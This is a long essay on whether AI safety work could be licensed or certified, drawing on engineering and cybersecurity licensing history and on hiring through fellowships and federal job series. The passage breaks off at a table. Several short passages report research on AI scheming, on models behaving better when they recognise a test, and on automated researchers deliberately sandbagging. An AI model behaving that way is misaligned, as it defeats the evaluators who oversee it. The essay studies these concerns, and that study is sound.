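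A task force led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson then looked at licensing for programmers whose mistakes could kill people, and unanimously opposed it. The fundamentals exam tested chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which most computer science students never studied. Licensing exams took about three years to update, and by then much of the software material would be out of date. The council had switched to multiple choice after legal challenges from people who had lost marks on written answers, and the task force doubted that multiple choice could measure skill with safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson thought other measures might work better, such as software standards and independent inspection of the software.

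NSPE, the Texas board, the IEEE Computer Society and IEEE-USA went ahead anyway. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reported that ten state boards wrote letters supporting a national software exam. Twelve people took the first exam in April 2013, and six passed.

The exam never attracted many more candidates. NCEES had given it five times, to 81 candidates in total, when it decided in February 2018 to end the exam after the April 2019 session. Its policy is to review any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time takers in two consecutive sessions, and only 19 people had registered for April 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 5.1 million Americans in computer and mathematical occupations in 2018.

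IEEE-USA InSight partly blamed the fundamentals exam and pointed software engineers to the computer engineering exam, which includes some software topics. That exam had 21 first-time takers in 2024–25.

Therefore, almost none of the 6.4% of computing workers who reported a license in 2025 are licensed software engineers. As LMI Institute's *New Data on the Attainment of Certifications and Licenses* explains, the survey doesn't ask which credential a person holds, so a programmer who used to teach might count as licensed because of an old teaching license.

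### Which explanation holds up?

Knight and Leveson argued that a licensing exam needs an agreed body of knowledge, and that safety-critical software had none. This explains ACM's refusal, but not why only 81 candidates took the exam that a committee had written by 2013. Texas also licensed engineers in 1937 without waiting for an exam. A legislature can license an occupation without settling what practitioners should know, although the public then learns less from the license.

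ACM's point about building codes is stronger. An engineer's approval means something partly because the design has to meet written rules, and another engineer can check whether it does. Without such rules, signing a program would show little more than the signer's opinion that the program was good.

The task force also predicted that nobody would accept a license that kept many people out while employers were short of programmers. The history of engineering fits this fairly well. States passed engineering licensing laws fastest in the 1930s, when unemployment was high and engineers had good reason to want fewer competitors, as Weber would have expected. But labor shortages can't explain why civil engineers hold licenses so much more often than electrical engineers, unless electrical engineers have been far harder to hire for decades. They also don't explain why so few people took the software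 exam voluntarily, since a voluntary exam keeps nobody out.

Harm from software can be hard to trace to one person, because the fault may lie with whoever wrote the requirements, one of fifty programmers, the testers or a supplier's code. Bridges also have many designers, and engineering law deals with this by making one person sign the plans and answer for them. The same rule could in principle apply to software, but it would be harder to follow. A bridge's plans are largely finished before construction starts, while a company may change its program every week and would need a new signature each time.

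The law has also given programmers less reason to want a license. Knight and Leveson report that American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because software engineering wasn't a licensed profession. A programmer who got a license might therefore have had to buy malpractice insurance, which in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year.

The role of employers and the fact that many engineers work inside firms form a single explanation, since employers sought the exemption for their own staff. This explanation fits the evidence best. Civil engineers often work for governments or sell designs to the public, while most electrical and industrial engineers work for private companies. Even within electrical engineering, 2,632 people took the power exam for the first time in 2024–25 and only 21 took the computer engineering exam. Power engineers often design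 systems for buildings and utilities, where the plans may need approval, but few computer engineers design such systems.

The exemption can't be the only reason, though. If it were, the fourteen states without one should have produced a steady supply of licensed programmers, but the whole country had only 81 candidates in five sessions. Licensing laws also don't always change what people do. Knight and Leveson mention that Oklahoma required a license to teach engineering design but never enforced the requirement.

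A county office won't issue a permit for a bridge without a licensed engineer's approval, so the builder has to hire one. No one stopped companies from releasing programs written by unlicensed programmers. For licensing to take hold in an occupation, the law probably has to require a license and an official has to check for it before work can go ahead. Employers' power helps explain why software never had either condition.

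### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a closer match for AI safety than bridge design is. Cybersecurity workers face opponents who change their methods, most work inside organizations, and employers have long complained of staff shortages. The field also became a matter of national security before people agreed on how to train for it.

In 2013 the US National Research Council considered whether to professionalize cybersecurity. The National Academies' *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity*, a chapter of the council's report, distinguishes between having enough workers and having workers with the right knowledge and skills. A demanding license might improve workers' skills but make it harder to find enough of them. Security Magazine's *Cyber Security Not Ready for Professionalization Standards* (2013) reported that the council considered it too early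 for such standards, and linked this conclusion to the staffing shortage.

The council's criteria are useful for other fields too. It advised professionalizing an occupation within cybersecurity only under three conditions:

- The occupation has well-defined and stable characteristics.
- Its workers have observed shortcomings that professionalization could help to fix.
- The benefits outweigh the costs.

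The council was concerned about more than a smaller supply of workers. A certificate may make an employer too sure that its holder is the best person for the job. A standard may be out of date by the time everyone agrees on it, or may discourage people from learning anything it leaves out. The council concluded that cybersecurity was too broad and varied to treat as one profession, so the case for professionalizing might differ between, for example, people who investigate break-ins and people who write security policy.

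Britain has gone further. The UK Cyber Security Council, which has a royal charter, awards professional titles, including Chartered Cyber Security Professional. These titles are certifications, not licenses. The council assesses people in a specialism such as security testing, which partly answers the American objection that the field is too broad.

The software exam suggests that a voluntary title like this will stay rare unless buyers require it. If British government departments hired only penetration testers who held the title, it would work much more like a civil engineer's license, at least in that part of the market.

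### What this predicts for AI safety

The self-taught evaluator introduced earlier would probably be right to ignore a new voluntary exam. If these cases are a guide, few people would take it unless a government, an insurer or a large developer asked for the result. The field may also be too small to sustain an exam. The 2025 count found about 100 people at organizations that specialize in evaluations. Even if a quarter of them took the exam each year, that would be about 25 people, half of the 50 first-time takers that NCEES looks for.

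If a state copied engineering law more closely, the rule might cover the wrong people. Our evaluator sells her services to developers, so she would be a consultant, the group Texas covered. A developer's employee who ran the same tests could be exempt. The license would then raise costs for independent evaluators but not apply to the staff who have the most access to the models and the most reason to please the company.

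A disaster could lead to a law quickly, but lawmakers would probably use whatever proposal was ready. Texas, for example, had 40 other states' laws to copy in 1937. People who want a particular rule for AI safety, or who want to avoid one, therefore have good reason to work out the details before a disaster happens. Texas also shows that lawmakers can respond to public alarm with a license that tests very little, and that employers may get an exemption once the alarm has passed.

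AI safety differs from software most in the number of employers. Millions of programmers work for a huge number of organizations, and no official could check all their programs before release. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a government could check each major release without licensing everyone who worked on it. That would give AI safety something like the county permit office, which software never had. Officials would still need the equivalent of a building code, and evaluators don't yet have one they could use to check each other's work.

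An engineer's approval of a bridge can also remain valid for decades, because the bridge changes little. An AI model may behave differently once its developer adds new tools or removes a safeguard, so an evaluator's report on it may go out of date. A license would make the evaluator answerable for the report, but someone would still have to decide when the model needs another evaluation.

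## What expertise does AI safety claim, and who disputes the claim?

Suppose a company about to release a new model asks a safety evaluator whether criminals could use it to break into computer networks. She has to identify the kind of danger it poses, predict how it will behave once a million people have it, and recommend safeguards. Abbott calls these tasks diagnosis, inference and treatment. Each requires both measurement and judgment, and people in other fields dispute mainly the judgment.

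### Is this model safe to release?

For the diagnosis, she gives the model 20 practice networks, and it breaks into six. Another evaluator could repeat this measurement. If the 20 are a fair sample of such networks, the model's true success rate is probably between 15% and 52%. But she also has to decide whether a practice network resembles a hospital's, and whether a 30% success rate is a moderate danger or a severe one. No experiment can determine the threshold between moderate and severe. AI companies set it themselves, in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks or responsible scaling policies. *Whose Safety?* objects that companies design these documents internally, without democratic deliberation or consultation with the communities affected.

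Some of the inference from tests to real use is arithmetic. Suppose a model does nothing harmful on its own initiative in 300 test runs. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300, so the evaluator can't confidently rule out a rate just under 1%. At a million sessions a day, that could mean thousands of incidents daily. The calculation holds only if real sessions resemble the tests, and they may not. Users will connect the model to tools the evaluator didn't have, and the model might recognize a test and behave better during it.

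Researchers study this last possibility as "scheming," in which an AI pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. In a paper quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a group of researchers warns that this work could repeat the mistakes of the scientists who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago. They argue that people who already expect AI to go rogue may read intentions into ambiguous behavior, and that a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers. They take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it.

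An AI safety evaluator might recommend a filter that blocks hacking requests. She can measure how many of 500 known attack requests it stops and how many honest security workers it turns away, but not how it will do against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Deciding whether the remaining risk is worth taking also means judging how much the company should value the model's benefits against harm to strangers, and skill at testing models gives her no special authority on that. A doctor also has to weigh benefits against risks, but can ask the patient what he wants.

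### How the field produces and checks its knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, has studied where these judgments come from. She and her coauthors began in 2022 by looking at 80,000 Hours and at who received money from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Their 2024 paper in *First Monday*, "Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", examines web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

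The paper concludes that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community," with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups shared an interest in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight). The paper gives the example of a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads safety research on the community's forums in her spare time. She ends up getting her friends, her career and her ideas about risk from the same people.

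In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that most recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or math, and that some came from philosophy and physics. She also said that the community's philanthropies had hundreds of millions of dollars, and that people built on each other's forum posts very quickly, without peer review. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that FTX money sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off from teaching, and that the professors thought of it as just another grant.

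Because the study starts with effective altruist money and forums, it was bound to find effective altruists, and it doesn't show how well its description fits other groups, such as the staff of a government institute. It also explains how beliefs spread without showing whether they are true. Two editors of the First Monday issue in which the paper appeared told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to get published, and that the authors reviewed one another's work. They did this because earlier reviewers had discouraged authors from naming power, but the arrangement somewhat resembles the friendly internal review that critics dislike in AI safety.

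When someone posted the paper on LessWrong, the few comments were mostly about how hard it was to read. A better reply from the field is *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Its author found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Many of the experts still thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, and 17 interviews can't show how common either position is, but they are evidence against the idea that everyone in the field thinks alike.

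Other insiders defend the informal methods as faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding machine learning conferences. The researchers said they were busy and didn't know how to write such papers. They also said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which mostly supports the complaint about informal methods.

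Membership in the AI Alignment Forum is also a credential. To join, a person has to earn existing members' trust, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong, and the moderators say that a job in alignment isn't enough. This rule is better than a degree requirement in one way, because members judge actual work, but a newcomer might want to challenge the views of those same members.

Applications to MATS, an AI safety fellowship, rose about twentyfold in three years. Transformer reports that a close circle of donors linked to effective altruism funds MATS and much of the field's other training. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. So a person can train, find a job and build a reputation in AI safety without anyone outside this circle judging their work.

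*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts much of Ahmed's description and proposes a code to fix the problem. Researchers would document their methods, disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, and share their materials publicly so that outsiders could challenge them. The code would help with most research, but it would be harder to follow for tests of dangerous abilities, because attackers could use any working attacks that were published.

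### Who else claims the work?

Machine learning researchers developed the methods behind today's models, so they have a strong claim to understanding how the models work. Some who specialize in language complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace the computations inside a model, ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. An exam written only by AI safety people could overlook the same research. But Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe," which weakens the field's complaints about how others did the work it neglected.

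System safety engineers treat accidents as failures of a whole system of equipment, operators, managers and rules. Nancy Leveson, who opposed licensing for programmers, is one of the best known. For an AI system that reads X-rays, such an engineer would trace how a wrong reading could reach a patient and add a check at each point. Jenna Burrell, one of the First Monday editors, favors this approach because people can better understand and control a system that has one job. The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model because nobody can list everything a million users will do with it. System safety may therefore be more useful to a hospital installing a model than to a company deciding whether to release one.

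In their literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety continues this older tradition and shouldn't be equated with existential risk. They cite work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and the internet. If they are right, much of the relevant expertise existed before anyone called it AI safety, and many of the people who have it are outside the LessWrong community.

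Computer security specialists could say that our evaluator's test is simply their job. For decades they have tested networks by breaking into them, and they are used to opponents who adapt. AI safety research has also moved toward their subject since 2020. But security specialists usually assume that the attacker is a person and that a known flaw can be patched. A flaw in a model often has no single location to patch, and some AI safety researchers worry that the model could act as the attacker.

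People in AI ethics and fairness research mostly dispute which harms evaluators should look for. Many of them think that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on harms already happening, such as hiring software that marks down qualified women. Engineers often reply that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. Some ethics work is specific, though. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) mentions social work professors who audited the fairness of a model for allocating child welfare services. An auditor of that model would need to know how child welfare agencies treat families, which a master's degree in computer science doesn't cover.

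Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres criticize the field more harshly, tracing both AI safety and the leading AI companies to a set of ideologies with roots in eugenics. Torres spent ten years in the movement they criticize. This history may help explain why the field worries about some harms and neglects others, but it can't show whether a particular test of an AI model's hacking ability works.

The dispute also affects whom the public and governments listen to. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety, and readers could mistake their views for expert consensus. She thinks policymakers should consult people who study AI's social effects at least as much as technical experts. This is also a claim to jurisdiction, and it is reasonable for the treatment step, where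 much of the decision concerns who bears the risk.

### How far apart are safety and ethics researchers?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the split between AI safety and AI ethics research. They used keyword lists and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, written by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched only that field's keywords, and as mixed if it matched both.

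| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Authors with at least two papers mostly worked within their own group, with 83.1% of coauthor links staying inside one group. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that the share would have been between 38% and 51% if they had chosen coauthors at random, depending on whether the mixed authors count as a group.

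Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, but half of the repeat authors had matched keywords from both sides. However, one fairness paper among twenty on safety would be enough to count an author as mixed. They also argue that a few people hold the two communities together, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing a great many papers, which has little to do with safety and ethics.

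The study's measure of distance is more informative. Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected by five or fewer coauthorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The gap is real but moderate. It may be wider in the field as a whole, because the study left out preprints and company reports, where a lot of AI safety research appears.

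*Studying People to Study AI* reports that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the two sides deal with each other: open confrontation, disengagement, separate coexistence, and critical attempts to build bridges. The coauthorship figures seem to fit separate coexistence best, though they can't show whether people who don't write together dislike each other or have never met.

### Is there anything stable to certify?

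An examiner needs correct answers, which can come from a theory that the field accepts or from a record of what has worked. Medicine's reformers could point to the role of bacteria in disease. If AI safety has neither an accepted theory nor a record of what has worked, an exam would mostly test whether candidates agree with the people who wrote it.

AI safety researchers haven't settled what the field covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simple definition under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this conflicts with how many researchers and organizations talk about the field. By that definition, the social workers who audited the child welfare model were doing AI safety work, but few of the field's fellowships would have prepared them for it. A certifying board would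 have to decide whether the social workers and our evaluator should sit the same exam. *Building and Governing AI Systems* notes that the popular name for such work has changed from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety, and treats the change as a sign that the communities involved have not yet become disciplines.

There is also little evidence of what works. Ahmed told Overthink that people in AI safety struggle to show measurable signs that they have made systems safer. Progress on narrow problems is easier to measure, since anyone can count how often a filter blocks a known attack. But fewer successful attacks in a test don't show that the released system did less damage.

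This argument works well against a general "AI safety professional" certificate but much less well against a narrow one. A certificate can be useful if it covers a few practices known to matter, as the least demanding midwife licenses did, even when experts disagree about nearly everything else.

Running an evaluation well may be such a practice. An examiner could give candidates a finished evaluation with errors planted in it. For example, the scoring program might record a crashed test as a failure by the model, making the model look less capable than it is. Some of the test answers might have appeared in the model's training data. The report might compare two models that had different amounts of time. Because the examiner planted the errors, she would know the right answers without needing any theory of AI risk. A harder version could ask candidates to find an ability that a developer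 had trained a model to hide.

The self-taught evaluator would probably do well on this exam, and some people with master's degrees wouldn't. But someone could find every planted error and still not know which dangers to test for, or predict badly how a model will behave after release. The exam would cover the measurements used in diagnosis but hardly touch inference, where a mistake could do the most damage. The examiner would also have to keep adding new errors as tools changed, and engineering's licensing exams were slow to keep up with such changes.

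### What if AI systems do much of the work?

The skills that are easiest to test in an exam are often the easiest to automate, because someone has already defined the correct answers. Software is starting to do some of this work; in October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool meant to speed up AI safety research. If programs can write the tasks, run them and check the scoring, a certificate in those skills could lose most of its value within a few years of its introduction.

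AI safety workers might try to keep interpretation and advice for themselves, as English accountants did, but that is where they have the least tested knowledge. They would also have to trust the programs. Suppose an AI system runs 1,000 evaluations overnight and makes a serious error in 20 of them. A person who checks 50 at random has about a 36% chance of missing all 20 errors, even if she recognizes every error she looks at.

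She may not recognize them, especially if the system hides them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites an Anthropic post titled *Automated researchers can subtly sandbag*, meaning that they can deliberately do worse work than they are capable of. Although an accountant doesn't have to worry that a spreadsheet will deliberately favor the company being audited, an evaluator who uses one AI model to judge another can't easily rule out that kind of favoritism, particularly if both models come from the same developer.

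In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that AI undermines credentials in general. Licensing bodies certify human judgment, which used to be scarce. AI systems can now produce competent-looking judgment, such as a diagnosis or a compliance report, for almost nothing. The law still requires a licensed person to sign, so the price stays high even though the work costs little, and the license holder keeps the difference. Clients also cannot tell from the signature how much of the work the signer did or understood.

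Spence's model gives some support to this, because employers can't use a signal to tell candidates apart if it is equally easy for all of them to produce. If anyone can get a plausible 40-page safety report from a chatbot in ten minutes, employers can no longer learn much from the report about the person who submits it. Written work samples could therefore lose their value unless the institute watches candidates do the work or asks them to defend it.

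However, Lovén offers an opinion without data, and writes about doctors, lawyers, engineers and accountants, not AI safety. The argument also depends on the word "competent-looking." If AI produces many reports that look right but some are wrong, people who can tell the difference become more valuable. Lovén accepts this, and lists verified information among the things that become scarce. So the argument is about what a credential should certify, and doesn't show that credentials are useless.

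Lovén suggests several replacements. A credential could cover one specific way of working with AI, much as a pilot needs a separate rating for some types of aircraft. It could make the holder strictly liable for any AI output she signs. Or a regulator could approve the whole workflow and pay less attention to the person. For our evaluator, liability would be the hardest to accept. She would be answerable for a prediction about a model that she didn't build and can't fully inspect, and an insurer would have almost no record of past losses to base her premium on. Approving the workflow seems more practical, because an inspector could plant errors in it and see how many the people and programs together catch.

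## How does hiring change when AI safety work moves into agencies and universities?

Suppose a self-taught evaluator posts a hacking test for AI models on a public forum. A researcher who reads it recommends her to a funder, who pays for six months of further work, and a nonprofit then hires her after a two-week paid trial. She never has to show anyone a degree, and at each step somebody either judges her work or trusts a person who has judged it. A government institute that wants the same skills usually can't hire this way, and neither can a university filling a permanent post.

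### Getting in without a degree

Much of the field still hires informally. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the MATS fellowship, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that applicants need a piece of work with their name on it, enough technical skill, and references from people the field trusts. He also advises them to write to hiring managers and apply to funders with their own proposals rather than wait for adverts. In eight interviews with AI safety organizations in 2026, nearly everyone said or implied that operations and management staff mostly came through personal connections.

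Fellowships are partly a response to this, since they give people without connections a way to make them. MATS pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor for 12 weeks of full-time research. It began with five people the organizers had nominated from an online course, and now takes about 120 at a time. MATS requires only that fellows be 18 when the program starts. They can come from any country and don't need earlier experience in AI safety. Each fellow receives a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, housing and meals.

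MATS accepted a third of its applicants in the summer of 2022 and now puts its acceptance rate at about 4% to 7%. It says that the strongest candidates have relevant research or skills, credible references and a clear commitment to the mission. Publications, blog posts and open-source projects all count as evidence.

| Stage | Applicants remaining | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
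| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' own review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The table comes from *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one page of an unsigned analysis of the program's records (MATS, 2026). Software seems to have written at least part of the analysis, so its numbers are provisional, though 5.7% fits the range on MATS's public website.

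Of the applicants who got no offer, 57% were eliminated between the first screen and the mentors' review. At that stage, a language model scored each application against a rubric, and the highest-scoring candidates went on to the mentors. So even this fairly informal route now depends on a standard form and an automatic score. Some mentors use a test much closer to the job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, for example, asks applicants to spend about ten hours on a small research problem and send him their findings.

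Kidd says that the median fellow is 27, about 15% have a PhD, and 20% have no bachelor's degree. That 20% is good evidence that informal entry finds people whom a degree requirement would exclude. But most of them seem to be students who will graduate in a year or two, so the figure overstates how many are like our evaluator. Such people do exist, including Chris Olah, a cofounder of Anthropic and one of the best-known interpretability researchers, who has no university degree.

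The applicants have more formal education than the entry rules require. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives their education from the sixth cohort to the tenth, though the figures for the tenth are incomplete. Between the sixth and ninth cohorts, the share in the doctoral category rose from 20% to 28%, while the share with only a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35%. (The page's written summary describes the opposite trend, but the table clearly shows this one.) Only 2% had never been to college. When nobody sets an educational requirement, applicants may keep adding qualifications because they can't tell how many are enough, as the study of licensing in Work in Progress suggested. Or AI safety may have become more attractive to people with doctorates.

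### How a fellowship becomes a credential

Kidd says that MATS gives fellows credibility but not formal accreditation. Seeing MATS on an application usually gives an employer more useful information than a degree certificate would. It shows that the candidate passed a very selective process, and the employer can call a senior researcher who supervised the candidate for three months and read the resulting paper.

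MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work on AI safety. This figure doesn't show whether fellows learned much, because a program that picks one applicant in twenty would probably have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 78% of respondents thought that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the program. But people can't easily know what they would have done otherwise, and grateful alumni may be more likely to answer. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more convincing. Even less is known about the other fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* observes that they seem to be researchers' default way into the field, but that there is little information on how many participants stay.

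Employers' advice makes a few programs more valuable. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of 38 people who run organizations in the field. When Barnes and Benjamin Todd asked how newcomers should prepare, several named the same programs. This advice is useful to a student, but once everybody follows it, an application that lists none of those programs starts to look weak, even if the applicant can do the work.

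Fellowships now have informal entry requirements. Kidd recommends that people who want to join MATS first take an introductory course and consider one of several smaller research programs, because earlier research experience helps. A person might therefore do a course, a part-time program and MATS before getting a job. Each step makes sense on its own, but together they can take more than a year, and no legislature or professional association decided that newcomers should spend that long.

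Established people also decide who may teach. A committee of 20 to 40 researchers and heads of organizations rates mentor applicants, and its ratings largely determine which subjects MATS covers. Kidd accepts that the committee may be biased in some ways, so MATS adds some mentors for variety. Medical schools had much the same power once a state recognized their diplomas, but our evaluator got a job without MATS.

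### Whom informal entry excludes

People with long careers elsewhere often find AI safety hard to enter. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* draws on conversations with dozens of them at effective altruism conferences. They took an introductory course, decided to change careers, and were then turned down early for lacking what the post calls "context," which roughly means familiarity with the field's ideas, people and vocabulary.

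In interviews in 2026, 18 experienced professionals and seven people involved in hiring made similar complaints. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in areas such as law, government, technology and health. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Nine candidates couldn't tell which achievements employers cared about. Five people involved in hiring said that questions about values tended to favor candidates who had attended the right events and knew the right words. In response to the interviews, a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, said several people had told her that former officials were too rigid for AI safety.

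Most of the professionals interviewed came forward after reading an earlier article about the problem, and people who had moved into AI safety easily had less reason to volunteer. The interviewers also had a stake in the subject because they were trying to enter the field themselves. Nobody checked whether the rejected candidates would have done better than the people who got the jobs, so the interviews show that many capable-sounding people are frustrated, but not how often employers choose badly.

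Employers can also defend their hiring practices. One organization received 670 applications for a single post. Reading each for five minutes would take about 56 hours, and even 30 seconds each would take nearly six. Another found that some candidates with impressive careers did surprisingly poor work in a trial, while one with a less suitable background did very well. According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organizations lack senior researchers to supervise newcomers. An organization with nobody free to train a recruit has good reason to want someone who can already do the work.

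How much someone needs to know about AI safety probably depends on the job. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests that a mid-career professional could learn the AI safety part reasonably well from a week's reading and a weekend workshop. That seems plausible for an accountant, who mainly needs to know accounting. It is much less plausible for someone choosing which dangers to test a model for, and some people who build the field's training programs doubt it even for management jobs.

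Lack of context can also lower an applicant's score before a mentor sees her application. For the research-heavy part of its program, MATS bases half of the total score on research skill, which it discounts according to how closely the applicant's experience matches the work. Applicants with direct experience keep their full research score, those with adjacent experience keep 85% of it, and those with distant experience keep 60%. If an epidemiologist with distant experience and a machine learning student with direct experience both earn 8 out of 10 for research skill, their total scores end up 1.6 points apart on a ten-point scale. The discount may well be right on average, but it applies equally to an epidemiologist who would have been excellent.

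Money is a further barrier. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* asks whether the field is selecting people who can afford a long period of uncertainty. The evaluator in our example needed free evenings to build a test before she could get a grant, and she needed the grant before anyone would employ her. A parent with rent to pay might not have had the time, or anyone to introduce her to a funder. Degrees also exclude people who can't afford them, but universities publish their fees and entry requirements, while someone who can't get in through informal routes may never learn what was missing.

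### Why public employers write the rules down

Governments have hired informally on a very large scale. For much of the nineteenth century, American presidents gave federal jobs to their party's supporters on the recommendation of people they trusted. In 1881 a man who believed he deserved a diplomatic post shot President Garfield. Two years later Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which opened some federal jobs to competitive examination. Britain had begun moving the same way in the 1850s, and its law now requires most civil service appointments to be on merit after fair and open competition.

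A nonprofit can hire a friend of a friend and answer only to its board. A public employer spends public money and exercises power over citizens, so it owes them all a fair chance at the job. It can show more easily that the chance was fair if everyone saw the same advert and faced the same criteria. Written criteria also make an appeal possible. If an institute rejects an evaluator for lacking a master's degree, a reviewer can check whether the advert required one and whether the successful candidate had it, but there is almost nothing to check if the reason was poor "research taste."

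Pay rules also encourage agencies to rely on degrees and experience. A company can offer a researcher whatever salary it takes to hire her, but most civil servants are paid on published grades, and someone has to explain why a newcomer starts on a higher grade than a colleague with ten years' service. A degree and years of similar work are easy to defend as reasons, even if they measure skill poorly.

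Government institutes also vet candidates for security, because an evaluator may see unreleased models or information about weapons. Officials check a candidate's identity and criminal record, and for sensitive posts they may also check her finances and foreign contacts. These checks assess whether she can be trusted with secrets and don't measure how well she writes tests. They can take months, and a company may make her an offer in the meantime.

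A public employer could treat all applicants alike and leave a record for appeals without a degree rule, by publishing a work sample and a marking scheme. A degree rule can also be illegal. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma for its better jobs. The rule excluded far more Black than white workers, although white employees without diplomas were already doing those jobs satisfactorily. The US Supreme Court held that an employer can't use such a requirement unless it is related to job performance. Written requirements therefore protect a public employer only if it can show that connection, and in AI safety it would have little evidence to offer.

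### One vacancy, two job series

Suppose the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wants to hire our evaluator. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, so a manager can't simply offer her the job.

The manager writes a description of the duties. A personnel specialist compares it with the government's list of occupations and assigns the post to a numbered job series and a grade or pay band. Each series has a qualification standard, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) writes for the whole government. The agency then advertises the post, and a personnel officer removes applicants who don't meet the standard. The process doesn't require anyone who knows about AI evaluation to look at the applicants until after this screening.

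Two series could fit the job. Series 1550, computer science, requires a bachelor's degree either in computer science or in another subject with at least 30 semester hours in mathematics, statistics and computer science. Half of those hours must be in mathematics or statistics and include differential and integral calculus. Experience can't replace the degree or the coursework, so the personnel officer would have to reject our evaluator, who left university after one year. A physics graduate with a few programming courses might pass this part of the check without having tested an AI model.

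Series 2210, information technology management, accepts experience. Applicants have to show that their work involved attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. For the senior grades they also need a year of specialized experience at the level just below, which no degree can replace. The evaluator's four years might therefore qualify her for a fairly senior post in this series, while the physics graduate would have to start near the bottom.

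The choice between Series 1550 and Series 2210 depends on how the manager describes the work. Series 1550 is for "professional" work, which federal personnel rules define as work that needs knowledge usually gained from a degree in the field. This is close to Abbott's idea that abstract knowledge makes a profession, except that the government treats a degree as proof of that knowledge. The specialist will probably choose 1550 if the description stresses research into how models behave, but 2210 is more likely if it stresses running and maintaining tests. A few sentences about the duties, perhaps copied from an older vacancy and read by a specialist who doesn't need to know anything about the evaluator's field, can therefore determine whether the evaluator may apply.

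Congress changed part of this process in December 2024 with the Chance to Compete Act. Agencies had often sorted applicants with questionnaires in which people rated their own skills, so an applicant who modestly chose "proficient" could lose to one who chose "expert" for every skill. The act directs agencies to move to assessments of actual skill, lets subject experts help design and run them, and makes it easier for agencies to share the results. It mainly affects how agencies test eligible applicants. It didn't open series like 1550 to people who have experience but no degree, because a separate law still allows OPM to require a degree for scientific, technical and professional jobs when it decides that nobody could do the work without one.

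Removing a degree requirement doesn't guarantee that employers will hire people without degrees. In 2024 researchers at Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute studied American companies that had dropped such requirements and estimated that the change affected fewer than one hire in 700. A manager with little time to choose between two promising applicants may still pick the one with a degree.

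### Three government employers

Individual adverts change from month to month, so the table compares the rules behind them, which change more slowly.

| Employer | Typical technical post | Is a degree needed? |
|---|---|---|
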